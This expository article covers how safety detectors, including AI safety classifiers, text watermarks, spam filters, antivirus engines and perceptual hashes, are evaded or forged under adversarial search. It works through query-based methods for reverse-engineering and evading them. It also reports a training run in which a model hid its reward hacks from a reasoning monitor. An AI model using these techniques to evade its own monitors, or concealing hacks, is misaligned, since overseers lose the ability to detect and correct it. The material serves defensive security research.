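# Safety detectors as attack objectives: classifiers, watermark detectors and uncertainty scores under adversarial search

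## What does it mean for a safety detector to become an attack objective?

Companies that run chatbots, email services and image generators depend on detectors, which are programs that check whether an input or output belongs to some class of concern. A safety classifier screens a chatbot's inputs and outputs for prohibited content. A watermark detector looks for a hidden statistical pattern that an AI provider put into its generated text or images. Spam filters screen email for unwanted messages, and anomaly detectors flag inputs that differ from ordinary traffic, as attacks often do.

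Most safety detectors compute a score and raise an alarm when the score is high enough. Anyone who can observe the score, or even just the alarm, can try variants of a message and keep those that move the score in the desired direction. In optimisation, an objective is the quantity that a search tries to raise or lower. A safety detector becomes an attack objective when an adversary uses its score, which the defender built to find bad content, to measure progress in such a search.

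### Scores, thresholds and errors

The detector computes a score s(x) from an input x and raises an alarm when s(x) reaches a threshold τ. The operator can withhold the score and report only the verdict, "alarm" or "no alarm".

A common type of text watermark gives a concrete case. While the model is writing, a secret watermark key splits the vocabulary at each step into a "green" list and the rest, and the software makes green words somewhat more likely. The detector, which holds the same key, counts them afterwards. *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision–Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) uses the standard formula. If a text of T tokens (words or pieces of words) contains G green ones, and γ is the fraction of the vocabulary on the green list, then

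s = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would produce, and the denominator is the typical size of a chance fluctuation. If the green list covers a quarter of the vocabulary, an ordinary text of 200 tokens would contain about 50 green tokens, give or take 6. A text of that length with 80 green tokens scores 4.9, so a detector with a threshold of 4 flags it. With six fewer green tokens, or 74, the text scores 3.9 and the detector doesn't flag it.

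A false positive occurs when a detector flags content it shouldn't, and a false negative occurs when it misses content it should flag. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. In the example, a threshold of 4 would flag roughly one unmarked text in 30,000, by the usual normal approximation. A threshold of 2 would catch more heavily edited marked texts, but it would also flag about one unmarked text in 44. No threshold eliminates both errors while the scores of the two kinds of content overlap, and much of an attacker's work is creating that overlap.

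*LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (2026) argues that a usable detector should disclose its score, its threshold and the expected false positive rate, not just a "watermarked" or "non-watermarked" label. These figures help a teacher or a court weigh a disputed text, but disclosing them also makes them available to anyone who wants to evade the detector.

### Evasion, forgery and the reversed score

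The most familiar attack is evasion, which means changing content so that the detector misses it. For watermarks, this is usually called removal. In *Fraternal Twins*, Quiring, Arp and Rieck (2017) wrote the attacker's task as an optimisation problem: given content x, find the change t that minimises d(t), a measure of how much t alters the content, while making the detector give the output the attacker wants on x + t. Most of the difficulty lies in keeping d(t) small, since the attacker wants to remove the watermark without losing the text. The best result often scores just under the detection threshold, where the content has changed as little as possible. Quiring et al. also pointed out that researchers on classifiers and researchers on watermarks had separately arrived at the same equation and developed similar attacks and defences without noticing.

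In forgery, the attacker instead searches for content that triggers the detector but does not belong to the class it is meant to detect. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attacker who falsely blames an AI provider for a defamatory sentence. Safety classifiers have a similar problem. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2024) showed that attackers can exploit a safeguard's false positives to block innocent users.

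Evasion and forgery both depend on a detector's mistakes, but a harm score can also be dangerous because it is accurate. If a score correctly ranks things from harmless to harmful, a search for higher scores will find more harmful things. Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi (2022) warned of this kind of risk in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, after a drug-design model's penalty for predicted toxicity was turned into a reward. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) presented the result as a "wake-up call" for the field. Nobody synthesised or tested the molecules. As the review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* notes, the work demonstrated how easily someone can redirect such a system, but did not establish how toxic the particular structures would be. Improving a detector's accuracy makes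 it harder to evade, but also makes its score more useful to someone searching for harmful results.

### What the attacker can observe

How well an attack works depends on what the detector returns to the attacker. There are four levels of access, but the labels in the literature do not match these levels or each other. A comparison of the terms in Milis et al. with those in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), shows these mismatches.

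| Access level | What the attacker observes | Term in Vassilev and colleagues | Term in Milis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No response from the detector | Black-box, without queries | No-box |
| Verdicts only | Alarm or no alarm for each input | Black-box, decision-based | Black-box |
| Scores | The number for each input | Black-box, score-based | Gray-box |
| Whole model | The detector's inner workings, with any keys | White-box | White-box |

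An attacker who can read scores is thus black-box under one scheme and gray-box under the other. Quiring and colleagues, in discussing model copying, classify access to returned scores as white-box. A claim that a detector withstands "black-box attacks" therefore means little unless we know what the attacker could read.

### A spam filter with five words

A toy spam filter illustrates the difference between scores and verdicts. It starts every message at 1 point. It adds 3 points for "free", 4 for "winner" and 2 for "urgent", and subtracts 2 for "meeting" and 1 for "thanks". A message with 5 points or more goes to the spam folder. The sender knows the five words and the threshold, but not the weights.

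The sender's message contains "free", "winner" and "urgent". It scores 10 and lands in the spam folder. The sender then tries five variants, each with one change.

| Message | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | Spam |
| Without "free" | 7 | Spam |
| Without "winner" | 6 | Spam |
| Without "urgent" | 8 | Spam |
| With "meeting" added | 8 | Spam |
| With "thanks" added | 9 | Spam |

A sender who sees only the verdicts learns that no single change is enough, but not which change came closest. A sender who sees the scores can work out the whole filter. The differences between these scores and 10 give the five weights, and subtracting the three positive weights from 10 gives the starting point of 1. The sender can then calculate the score of all 32 possible combinations of words without sending anything. Dropping "winner" and adding "meeting" gives a score of 4, so the seventh message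 gets through.

With only verdicts, the sender has to keep guessing. The five changes form ten pairs, three of which work. In the worst case, seven pairs fail before the eighth succeeds, bringing the total to fourteen messages instead of seven. Even the verdicts on all 32 combinations would not determine the weights, because doubling every weight, the starting point and the threshold would leave each verdict unchanged. But the sender does not need the weights, only one acceptable message on the right side of the threshold.

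An attacker can also use the weights for forgery. A colleague's note containing "meeting" and "thanks" scores −2, and adding "free" and "winner" raises its score to exactly 5.

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) established the general form of this result. A linear model with d weights and a constant has d + 1 unknowns, so an attacker can solve for them with d + 1 suitable queries that return scores. A model with weights for five words takes six queries. The same holds for logistic regression, a standard classifier that turns a weighted sum z into a probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)), because anyone can invert that formula to recover z. The researchers tested this on Amazon's machine-learning service, using models they had trained themselves as stand-ins for a victim's. They copied two logistic regression models exactly, one with 650 queries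 in 70 seconds and the other with 1,485 queries in 149 seconds. When they assumed a service that returned only class labels, the attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries for some kinds of model, which still would not have taken long at 2016 speeds. The copies still agreed with the originals on more than 99% of possible inputs.

Real detectors are rarely this simple. Six queries will not expose a neural network, because it is not a sum of word weights, but the attacker can still see from its score whether the last change helped. Some watermark detectors are close to the toy example and add up a contribution from each token. Milis and colleagues note that the change in a text's overall p-value (the probability of so high a score by chance) when a token is added or removed approximately reveals that token's score. An attacker can therefore estimate the individual token scores even if such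 a detector publishes only one p-value per text.

### Surrogates, adaptive attacks and Kerckhoffs's principle

An attacker who cannot query the detector often, or at all, can practise on a surrogate, a stand-in that the attacker can study freely. In the usual arrangement, described by Vassilev and colleagues, the attacker trains a substitute model, prepares an attack with full knowledge of it, and then tries the attack on the real target. This works often enough to matter because the decision boundaries of separately trained models tend to partly overlap. Some surrogates require no queries to the target, so denying outsiders all access does not rule out informed attacks.

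An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. Under the strict definition in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), the attacker starts once the defence is completely specified, uses that knowledge, and is limited only by the threat model, the stated assumptions about what an attacker can do. If the defender then repairs the defence, the attacker can study the repair. Older attacks prove much less because they were designed for other defences, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls an evaluation that relies on them "of very limited utility". Adaptive testing is hard to do well, even for people who intend to. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got past thirteen published defences whose inventors had tried to test them adaptively. More recent evaluations of chatbot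 defences also give the attacker knowledge of the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), for example, the automated attacker received the detectors' confidence scores and flags.

This habit of assuming a well-informed enemy rests on a rule from cryptography. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a military cipher. The second was that the system must not need secrecy and could fall into enemy hands without harm. He meant the material part of the system, such as its tables, dictionaries and machines, and not the key. Too many people would have to handle these materials for them to stay hidden through a long campaign. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, gives the modern statement that security must lie "in the choice of its keys only", which the mathematician Claude Shannon shortened to "the enemy knows the system". The reasoning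 is that every secret is a possible point of failure, so a system should have few secrets and they should be easy to replace.

Watermarks fit this scheme fairly well because a provider can change their key. A learned safety classifier fits it badly because its weights are both the mechanism and the secret, and replacing them means retraining the classifier. People disagree about whether operators should hide such a detector anyway.

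### Defenders search too

Developers run the same kind of search against their own systems. The NIST glossary defines red teaming as a structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, often by adversarial methods. A scoring model lets developers automate much of this work. *MAGIC* (2026) trains an attacker model and a defender model against each other, with rewards based on whether Qwen3Guard, a published safety classifier, judges the answers harmful. It also uses the classifier to penalise refusals of harmless requests, because a defender that refused everything would otherwise look perfectly safe. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) applies a similar scheme to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks. The attacker's reward for a task rises as the defender's performance on it falls, and the defender has to stay safe while completing the legitimate part of the task.

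If Qwen3Guard, the scoring model, classifies a harmful answer as harmless, the defender model receives the same reward as for a safe one, and further training may push it towards the harmful answers that the classifier misses.

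## Where did this happen before large language models?

Long before chatbots had safety classifiers, spammers searched for ways past email filters, malware authors for ways past antivirus engines, and music fans and researchers for ways past copy-protection watermarks. In 2021, outsiders extracted Apple's photo-matching function from its devices and soon found ways to fool it. In 2022, a drug-discovery team reported that it had reversed its own toxicity predictor as an experiment.

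### Spam filters

By the early 2000s, many email services relied on statistical filters, which learn from labelled messages how strongly each word suggests spam. Anyone with an account on such a service could query its filter by sending a message to the account and checking which folder it reached. The most popular kind, naive Bayes, treats each word as independent evidence and adds the evidence up:

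score = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)].

As in the five-word toy filter, each word has a weight, which is positive if the word is more common in spam. A real filter learns hundreds of thousands of these weights from data.

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) was the first formal study of the problem. Spammers had learned to insert innocent words and break up suspicious ones with punctuation, so engineers kept rebuilding their filters by hand. Existing learning methods for changing data assumed that the changes were unrelated to the classifier, but spammers were changing their messages to evade it.

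Dalvi and colleagues modelled spam filtering as a game between the filter's owner and the spammer. The owner gains from correct decisions and loses from errors. The spammer gains when a message gets through, but each change costs some revenue because a heavily disguised advertisement sells less. A spammer who knows the filter completely does best by finding the least costly set of changes that brings the score below the threshold, and making them only if they cost less than a delivered message earns.

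In the toy filter, the sender's message scores 10 and has to get below 5. Suppose that dropping either "free" or "winner" costs the sender 3 units in lost sales, while dropping "urgent", adding "meeting" or adding "thanks" costs 1 unit each. The three 1-unit changes together only bring the score down to 5, which is still spam. The cheapest solution is to drop "winner" and either drop "urgent" or add "meeting", at a cost of 4. A sender who earns 5 units from a delivered message will do this, but one who earns 3 will give up. A filter that spammers could beat can therefore still deter those who would lose more by beating it than they would earn.

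The owner can also work out which disguises a rational spammer would choose and adjust the filter to expect them. In spam experiments, Dalvi and colleagues found that a filter built this way could greatly outperform a standard one. But they assumed that each side knew the other's costs and that the spammer did not know the filter had been adjusted. They left open the general question of a stable outcome, because computing one is usually intractable.

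In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how many innocent-looking words a spammer with limited knowledge would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through a filter. They tested a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter, which is a form of logistic regression, after training both on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Their companion paper, *Adversarial Learning*, covers the theory of reverse-engineering such filters.

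| What the spammer could observe | Naive Bayes: words added (queries) | Maximum entropy: words added (queries) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Verdicts, shorter search | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Verdicts, longer search | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The maximum entropy filter was the more accurate of the two, missing 31% less spam at the same false positive rate. But it was far easier to beat for a spammer who could query it, because it gave some words very large weights that a search could find. Accuracy on ordinary mail was therefore a poor guide to how well the filter would resist attack.

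When attackers made no queries to the filter, their choice of words mattered a great deal. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam because spammers had already overused them. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Virus Bulletin, 2006) cited this finding when reviewing the evidence that such attacks worked at all. The 112 and 149 words in the table came from a better-informed guess based on public collections of text.

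The number of queries worth sending depended on the target. Lowd and Meek thought that sending 100,000 test emails would be reasonable to get 10 million messages past a filter, but that even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts.

Lowd and Meek considered adding random errors to the spam filter's answers but expected attackers to average them out with more queries. The only remedy they found effective was frequent retraining. The attacks had reduced blocked spam by 63% to 87% for the naive Bayes filter and by more than 99% for the maximum entropy filter. After retraining on examples of the attack, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had originally. The experiment did not include a spammer who then looked for new words, and they wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" that owners can retrain faster than spammers can search.

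Retraining also gives spammers some influence over the filter, because their messages become its training data. Virus Bulletin's review describes a test in which doctored messages raised a filter's false positive rate by making it more likely to classify mail as spam.

### Copy-protection watermarks

Film and music companies hoped to stop illegal copying by hiding watermarks in recordings and building detectors into players, which would refuse to play or copy a disc or file that broke the rules. Anyone who owned a player could then test altered recordings on its detector for as long as they liked without the companies knowing. The player revealed only whether it accepted a recording, but researchers had shown in the 1990s that such yes-or-no answers could be enough to remove a watermark. They called this an oracle attack, after the computer-science term for a device that answers questions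 without explaining its answers.

In September 2000, the Secure Digital Music Initiative, a group of music and electronics companies, invited the public to try to remove its proposed watermarks from sample recordings. An online service told participants whether each attempt had succeeded. A team led by Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton University, reported that it had defeated all four watermarks. In April 2001, the team withdrew a planned talk on its results after the recording industry sent a letter warning of legal action. The team presented the work that August, after the industry had said it would not sue.

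Academic researchers ran later contests more openly. In Break Our Watermarking System (BOWS), which began in December 2005, participants received marked images and access to an online detector, and they succeeded in the task of removing the marks with as little damage to the images as possible. For the second contest, in 2007, Teddy Furon and Patrick Bas designed a scheme called Broken Arrows with such attacks in mind. According to Quiring and colleagues, the scheme uses several watermarks and checks only the one nearest to the image, so comparing many marked images reveals less. Its decision boundary, the surface that separates marked from unmarked images, also has small indents called "snake traps" that catch an attacker who moves along it at random. These stop some attacks, but others can still approximate the boundary.

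In 2017, Quiring and colleagues compared attacks on watermarks with attacks on machine learning. They likened an oracle attack on a watermark to evading a classifier. They likened watermark estimation, in which the attacker works out the hidden pattern, to copying a model. An attacker who has estimated a watermark can both remove it cleanly and forge it by adding it to other content.

The comparison was useful in practice because each field had defences that the other lacked. Machine-learning researchers had combined an ordinary classifier with a second model that recognises only plausible inputs. Quiring and colleagues added such a check to a watermark detector. The check measured how far a submitted image was from normal variations of the marked picture, such as compressed or brightened copies. If the distance was too great, the detector gave random answers. They tested this defence on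 50 photographs against one of the best oracle attacks of the time.

With a suitable cut-off, the attack failed. The final images still had a detectable watermark, and their quality was substantially lower. The attack succeeded again when the cut-off was looser. Tightening the cut-off risked more false positives and gave the attacker a new boundary to exploit. The test did not include an adaptive attack.

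Watermark researchers had built detectors that store earlier queries. An attacker who wants to locate the decision boundary has to send unusually many inputs close to it, and the owner can look for that pattern. According to Quiring and colleagues, nobody had yet tried this in adversarial machine learning. They applied it to decision trees, a simple kind of classifier, and found it effective against a known attack for copying them. The method works only when the owner runs the detector and can see the queries, which is not the case for a detector inside a customer's disc player.

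### Antivirus engines

Antivirus companies have to sell their products to the public, so malware authors can buy them and test their malware before releasing it. Testing against dozens of products takes a lot of work, since someone has to install each one, keep it updated and stop it from reporting suspicious files to its maker. Criminal "counter-antivirus" services did this work for a fee.

*The Rise and Fall of Scan4You*, by the security company Trend Micro, describes one of the largest such services. Scan4You opened in 2009 and checked files against more than 35 antivirus engines. Anyone could sign up. A single scan cost 15 cents, and a $30 monthly subscription covered 100,000 scans. Lowd and Meek's longest search against a spam filter took about 69,000 queries, which would have fitted within one month's subscription. Trend Micro estimated that the service earned only about $15,000 a month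 in 2013, far less than online banking fraud could bring in.

Anyone, including malware authors, could already test files for free on VirusTotal, a legitimate service that checks each file with more than 70 antivirus scanners and blocklists, according to its *How it works*. But VirusTotal shares the results with the companies behind those scanners, which use them to improve their products, so malware authors who tested there would be warning the defenders. Scan4You offered a similar service but promised not to share anything. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit (2020) called anonymity the service's "key feature" when it upheld the conviction of one of Scan4You's operators.

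According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service "Scan4you" Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison*, one Scan4you customer tested malware that thieves later used to steal about 40 million payment card numbers, a theft that cost one retailer about $292 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Hacker linked to Target data breach gets 14 years in prison* (2018) connects the service with the 2013 breach at the retailer Target. The developer of Citadel, a malware toolkit that infected more than 11 million computers, built Scan4you's automated interface into the toolkit so that its users could scan without visiting the website.

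A jury convicted the operator, Ruslans Bondars, in May 2018, and the judge found a loss of $20.5 billion. Bondars had argued that the tool had legal uses and that he was not responsible for illegal ones. The damage figures cover what the customers' malware did, and nobody knows how much of that would have happened without the testing.

Scan4You promised its users secrecy, and its operators had mostly blocked the antivirus engines from reporting scanned files. But the service also checked web addresses, and those requests went to Trend Micro's servers. Trend Micro's *Counter Antivirus Service Scan4You Operators Convicted* explains that criminals usually checked their addresses just before a new campaign, so the requests gave the company early warning. It watched them from 2012 onwards, blocked many of the addresses before anyone could use them, and passed findings to the FBI.

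Scan4You went offline in May 2017, after its operators were arrested. Trend Micro expected its customers to move to VirusCheckMate, the only major competitor still running, but saw no significant growth there and concluded that most had stopped using public services. Some may have turned to private ones, which experienced criminals had been running for years.

The market still existed on 27 May 2025, when US authorities, working with Dutch and Finnish police, seized four domains and a server. One of the domains was AVCheck, according to The Record's *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware*. Netherlands Police's *Key service for malware developers taken offline* calls AVCheck one of the largest counter-antivirus services in the world. The other three domains belonged to "crypting" services, which disguise malware so that antivirus programs have trouble recognising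 it. A customer could alter a program with a crypting service, then use a counter-antivirus service to check whether antivirus programs still detected it.

Investigators made undercover purchases to confirm what the sites were for and linked the services to known ransomware groups, which extort money by locking victims' data, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Texas' *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized*. In January 2026, Dutch police arrested a 33-year-old man at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport on suspicion of running AVCheck, as SC Media's *Suspected AVCheck mastermind arrested in Netherlands* and Red Hot Cyber's *AVCheck Malware Service Shut Down* (2026) reported.

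VirusTotal has dealt with the same problem through its access rules. It sells a private service to organisations that need to examine confidential files they cannot share with security companies. According to VirusTotal's *Private Scanning*, the private reports include many kinds of analysis but no antivirus verdicts, so customers who want the verdicts cannot keep the file private.

### Apple's NeuralHash

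In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would check photos for known child sexual abuse material before uploading them to iCloud, its online storage service. The detector relied on a perceptual hash, a function that gives each image a short code, with the same or similar codes for images that look alike. It would compare each photo's code with a database of codes from known abuse images. After about 30 matches on one account, Apple's staff would review the flagged images.

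Apple encrypted the database so that neither the phone nor its owner could determine whether a photo had matched. But the hash function, NeuralHash, had to run on the phone, and an early version was already in Apple's operating systems. Within two weeks of the announcement, a developer had extracted it and published instructions for rebuilding it. Others quickly produced collisions, pairs of different images with the same hash.

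Someone might use collisions to incriminate a person by sending them harmless-looking pictures that matched the database. Apple replied that it had planned for this. According to a report by The Verge, quoted in *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021), Apple would check any flagged image with a second hash function that ran on Apple's servers and whose details were not public. If the two functions disagreed, the system would discard the match before a human saw the image.

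The blog Educated Guesswork listed three obstacles for a forger: the secret database, the second hash and the human reviewers. It noted that keeping the database secret would not stop someone who already had one of its abuse images, since they could compute that image's code with the extracted function. The forger would still have needed more than 30 matching pictures and a way to get them all onto the victim's phone.

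The second hash was easier to protect than NeuralHash because it stayed on Apple's servers, where the company could change it without updating anyone's phone. But it examined only images that NeuralHash had already flagged, so it could cancel a false alarm but could not catch an image that had evaded NeuralHash. Nobody learned how well it worked in practice, because Apple postponed the system in September 2021, after widespread criticism over privacy, and abandoned it the following year.

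Facebook released the code of its image hash, PDQ, in 2019, so anyone can run and study it. Microsoft has not published the algorithm for PhotoDNA, which many online platforms use to find known abuse images, and licenses it only to organisations that it approves. This limits how many people can experiment with PhotoDNA, but researchers have still found flaws. *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, USENIX Security 2026) reports black-box collisions for both NeuralHash and PhotoDNA. It also notes that governments are considering checks on users' devices for encrypted messaging services. A company that adopted such checks would have to put its hash function where outsiders could extract it, as Apple did.

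### A toxicity predictor in reverse

Drug developers use toxicity predictors to discard dangerous candidates before paying to make them. Urbina and colleagues, at a small American company, used theirs to search for toxic candidates instead, for a conference on the security implications of new technology. The search returned many that the model rated as highly toxic.

The researchers had full access because they owned the system. They withheld the details when they published their warning. They also suggested that developers offer such models through an online interface instead of distributing copies, so that developers can control who uses the models. This would help only partly, since similar software and data were already public.

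The remedies from the other cases do not work well here. Retraining would only make the predictor a better guide for the search, and checking for implausible inputs would not help much, because the person misusing the model wants plausible molecules.

### What the cases share and where they differ

In all five cases, someone could easily try many inputs and learn from the results. Most attackers of spam filters, disc players and antivirus engines saw only verdicts, not scores, and the verdicts were enough.

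The cases differ most in whether the detector's owner could see the search. Apple could not observe experiments with an extracted copy of NeuralHash, nor could record companies observe experiments with a player. An email service received every test message, though mixed in with ordinary mail. The antivirus case gives the best evidence that this visibility matters, because criminals paid Scan4You for roughly what VirusTotal offered free so that defenders could not watch their search. When part of this search activity leaked to Trend Micro, the company was able to block attacks before they began.

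Some detectors were also harder to replace than others once attackers had learned to beat them. An email service can retrain its filter overnight, but a record company cannot change the watermark in discs it has already sold, and switching to a new image hash means recomputing the hash of every picture in the database.

Legal action had mixed results. Prosecuting Scan4You's operators shut down a service that had helped criminals for eight years. The recording industry's threat against Felten's team delayed publication of the watermarks' flaws by a few months but did not fix them.

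## Why do detectors fail under search, and how much must the attacker know?

In Lowd and Meek's spam tests, the more accurate of the two filters was also easier to beat. This can happen because developers measure accuracy on the messages people happen to send, while an attacker chooses which message to send.

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives the standard definitions of the two kinds of error. For a classifier f and inputs x with correct labels y, the ordinary error is

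R(f) = E[ 1{f(x) ≠ y} ],

which is simply the share of ordinary inputs that f gets wrong. The worst-case error, or robust risk, is

R_ε(f) = E[ max 1{f(x̂) ≠ y} ], with the maximum over all x̂ within distance ε of x.

In the worst-case setting, an attacker may replace each input with any other input within distance ε, and the detector fails if it gets any of those inputs wrong. A detector that errs on one input in 1,000 has an ordinary error of 0.1%, but its worst-case error could be 100% if every input has one of those mistakes within distance ε.

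An attacker can find a detector's rare mistakes even by guessing blindly. If each variant of a blocked message had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 3,000 variants would succeed about 95% of the time. Real variants of one message tend to fail together, so guessing is less effective in practice. Feedback from the detector makes the search more effective because the attacker can build on the variants that came closest to getting through.

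### Goodhart's law

A learned detector relies on features that go with the class in its training data. The word "winner" goes with spam, but it is not what makes a message spam, and a sender can advertise the same product without it. One way to picture this is to split the detector's score into two parts:

s(x) = h(x) + e(x),

where h(x) is how harmful the content really is and e(x) is the detector's error. On ordinary content the errors may be small enough for the score to rank most things correctly. But an attacker wants content with a high h and a low s, which means content with a large negative e. The search therefore picks out the inputs on which the detector is most wrong.

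The failure of detectors under search is an example of Goodhart's law. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

The law also applies to the reversed toxicity predictor. A search for the highest scores finds molecules that are toxic, but also molecules whose toxicity the model overestimates.

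An accident at Google illustrates that Goodhart's law does not require an adversary. Models in training sometimes find shortcuts, or reward hacks, that earn a high score without doing the task as intended. Developers can look for these in the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Dragan and Popa reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) that a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Training could then reduce the penalty either by making the model take fewer shortcuts or by making it mention them less.

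The measurements appear in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). They come from a small training run that was not part of any production model. Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, which would have looked like a great improvement to anyone who judged the model by its reasoning. But signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks rose by about as much as the signs in the solutions did, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

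In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the decline, although the comparison involves only two runs. Leaving out the incriminating words lowered the penalty, so training favoured it, even though nobody was trying to deceive the detector.

### Learning to evade from verdicts alone

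The sender in the five-word spam example needed at most fourteen messages to get past the filter using only its verdicts. An attacker cannot feasibly try every combination of hundreds of thousands of words. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek asked when an attacker can still find a good way to evade the filter.

Their attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, and can submit any other message to learn the verdict. A cost function a(x) measures how much worse a message x is, for the attacker's purposes, than the message the attacker would ideally send. Writing c(x) = 0 for "the filter passes x", the lowest cost the attacker can hope for is

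MAC(c, a) = min a(x), over all x with c(x) = 0.

MAC stands for minimal adversarial cost. Lowd and Meek call a type of classifier learnable if an attacker can always find a message with this cost using a polynomial number of queries, meaning a number that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The number of word combinations, by contrast, doubles with every word added. Lowd and Meek also consider attackers who settle for a cost within some factor k of the minimum. The attacker doesn't have to copy the classifier in either case.

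Their main theorems concern linear classifiers, which add up weighted features as the two spam filters do. If the features can take any numerical value and the cost of a change is proportional to its size, the attacker can get as close to the minimum cost as they like. A linear classifier's boundary is flat, so a few points on it determine its tilt. The attacker can find each point by repeatedly halving an interval, and ten halvings shrink it about a thousandfold.

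Words are harder because a message either contains a word or doesn't, which leaves no range of values to halve. Lowd and Meek proved that determining whether a particular word can ever change the verdict is NP-complete, and computer scientists generally believe such problems have no fast general solution. Even so, when every change counts equally, the attacker can always find a passing message with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

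The reason is that a list of changes much longer than necessary can be shortened. Suppose the attacker has a passing message with twelve changes, and another passing message exists with only five. Then, leaving aside any changes the two messages share, at least one of the five must lower the score by more than some two of the twelve combined. Swapping it for those two shortens the list. Such improvements run out only when the list is at most twice as long as the shortest possible one, so an attacker can evade a filter with relatively few changes without knowing most of its weights.

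Lowd and Meek tested this on their two spam filters, with 1,000 runs for each filter and word list. When the attacker could choose from 23,000 dictionary words, the median search took 261,000 queries against naive Bayes and 119,000 against maximum entropy. Restricting the choice to the 1,000 most common words cut the medians to 25,000 and 10,000. The results were usually within 17% of the minimum cost and never more than 50% above it. These figures exclude the runs that found no feature that changed the verdict, which were 16.3% of runs for naive Bayes and 27.6% for maximum entropy.

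The theorems assume conditions that favor the attacker. The attacker knows which features the classifier uses and can construct an input with any combination of them, and the classifier never changes and gives the same answer every time. Lowd and Meek left open what happens when a filter's answers are noisy or its owner keeps retraining it. The theorems also don't cover neural safety classifiers, because their decision boundaries are not flat.

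Some classifiers are hard to search. Lowd and Meek describe one that accepts only two inputs. The attacker knows one of them but would prefer the other, and finding it takes a lucky guess or an exponentially long search. But a chatbot's filter cannot be nearly as strict, because the chatbot has to accept an enormous variety of harmless messages.

### Detecting altered inputs

An adversarial example is an input slightly altered to make a classifier fail. Classifying such inputs correctly proved difficult, so many researchers tried to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten of these detectors. Many missed adversarial examples even when the attacker ignored the detector. They also found that properties researchers had considered intrinsic to adversarial examples were not.

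Tramèr later proved that the two tasks are closely linked. In his proof, a detector is a classifier that can also answer "reject". It is robust at distance ε on an input x if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version of x within distance ε. Tramèr showed how to turn such a detector into a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2, with an error rate no higher than the detector's.

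The construction is short. Suppose the classifier receives x̂, an altered version of x at most ε/2 away.

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and return its label.

The search in step 2 always succeeds, because the original x is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. The search might find some other input x′ first, but x′ is also within ε/2 of x̂, so it is within ε of x, where the detector gives no wrong labels.

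Engineers use the same idea to correct errors in digital messages. If a sender transmits each bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because it takes three flips to turn one codeword into the other. But the receiver can correct only one flip, by choosing the nearer codeword.

Tramèr also proved a converse: a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε, though the detector may reject ordinary inputs more often. In both directions, the construction may have to search a whole neighbourhood of inputs, which is infeasible for a large neural network, so the theorem does not provide a practical classifier. It is mainly useful for checking whether a claim about a detector is plausible.

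For example, one published detector for small colour photographs was reported to have 75% accuracy against alterations of size 2.9, counting rejected alterations as successes. By the theorem, this result implies a classifier with 75% accuracy on such photographs under alterations of size 1.45, but the best known classifier reached only 30%. Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors and found that 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any that existed, although none of the inventors had claimed such a breakthrough. Most had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, not adaptive ones. Another detector was reported to withstand changes larger than the average distance between a handwritten digit and the nearest image of a different digit, which would let an attacker turn one digit into another.

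An implausible claim about a detector could still be true, because a slow classifier might achieve what a fast one cannot, which would make a good detector less surprising. Tramèr thinks this is unlikely, since the evidence suggests that classifiers are limited by training data rather than computing power, and his construction needs no extra data. Results for certified defences, whose robustness is mathematically proven, closely match the theorem. The best certified classifier he cites was correct on 39% of images at one distance, and a certified detector achieved 37% at twice that distance.

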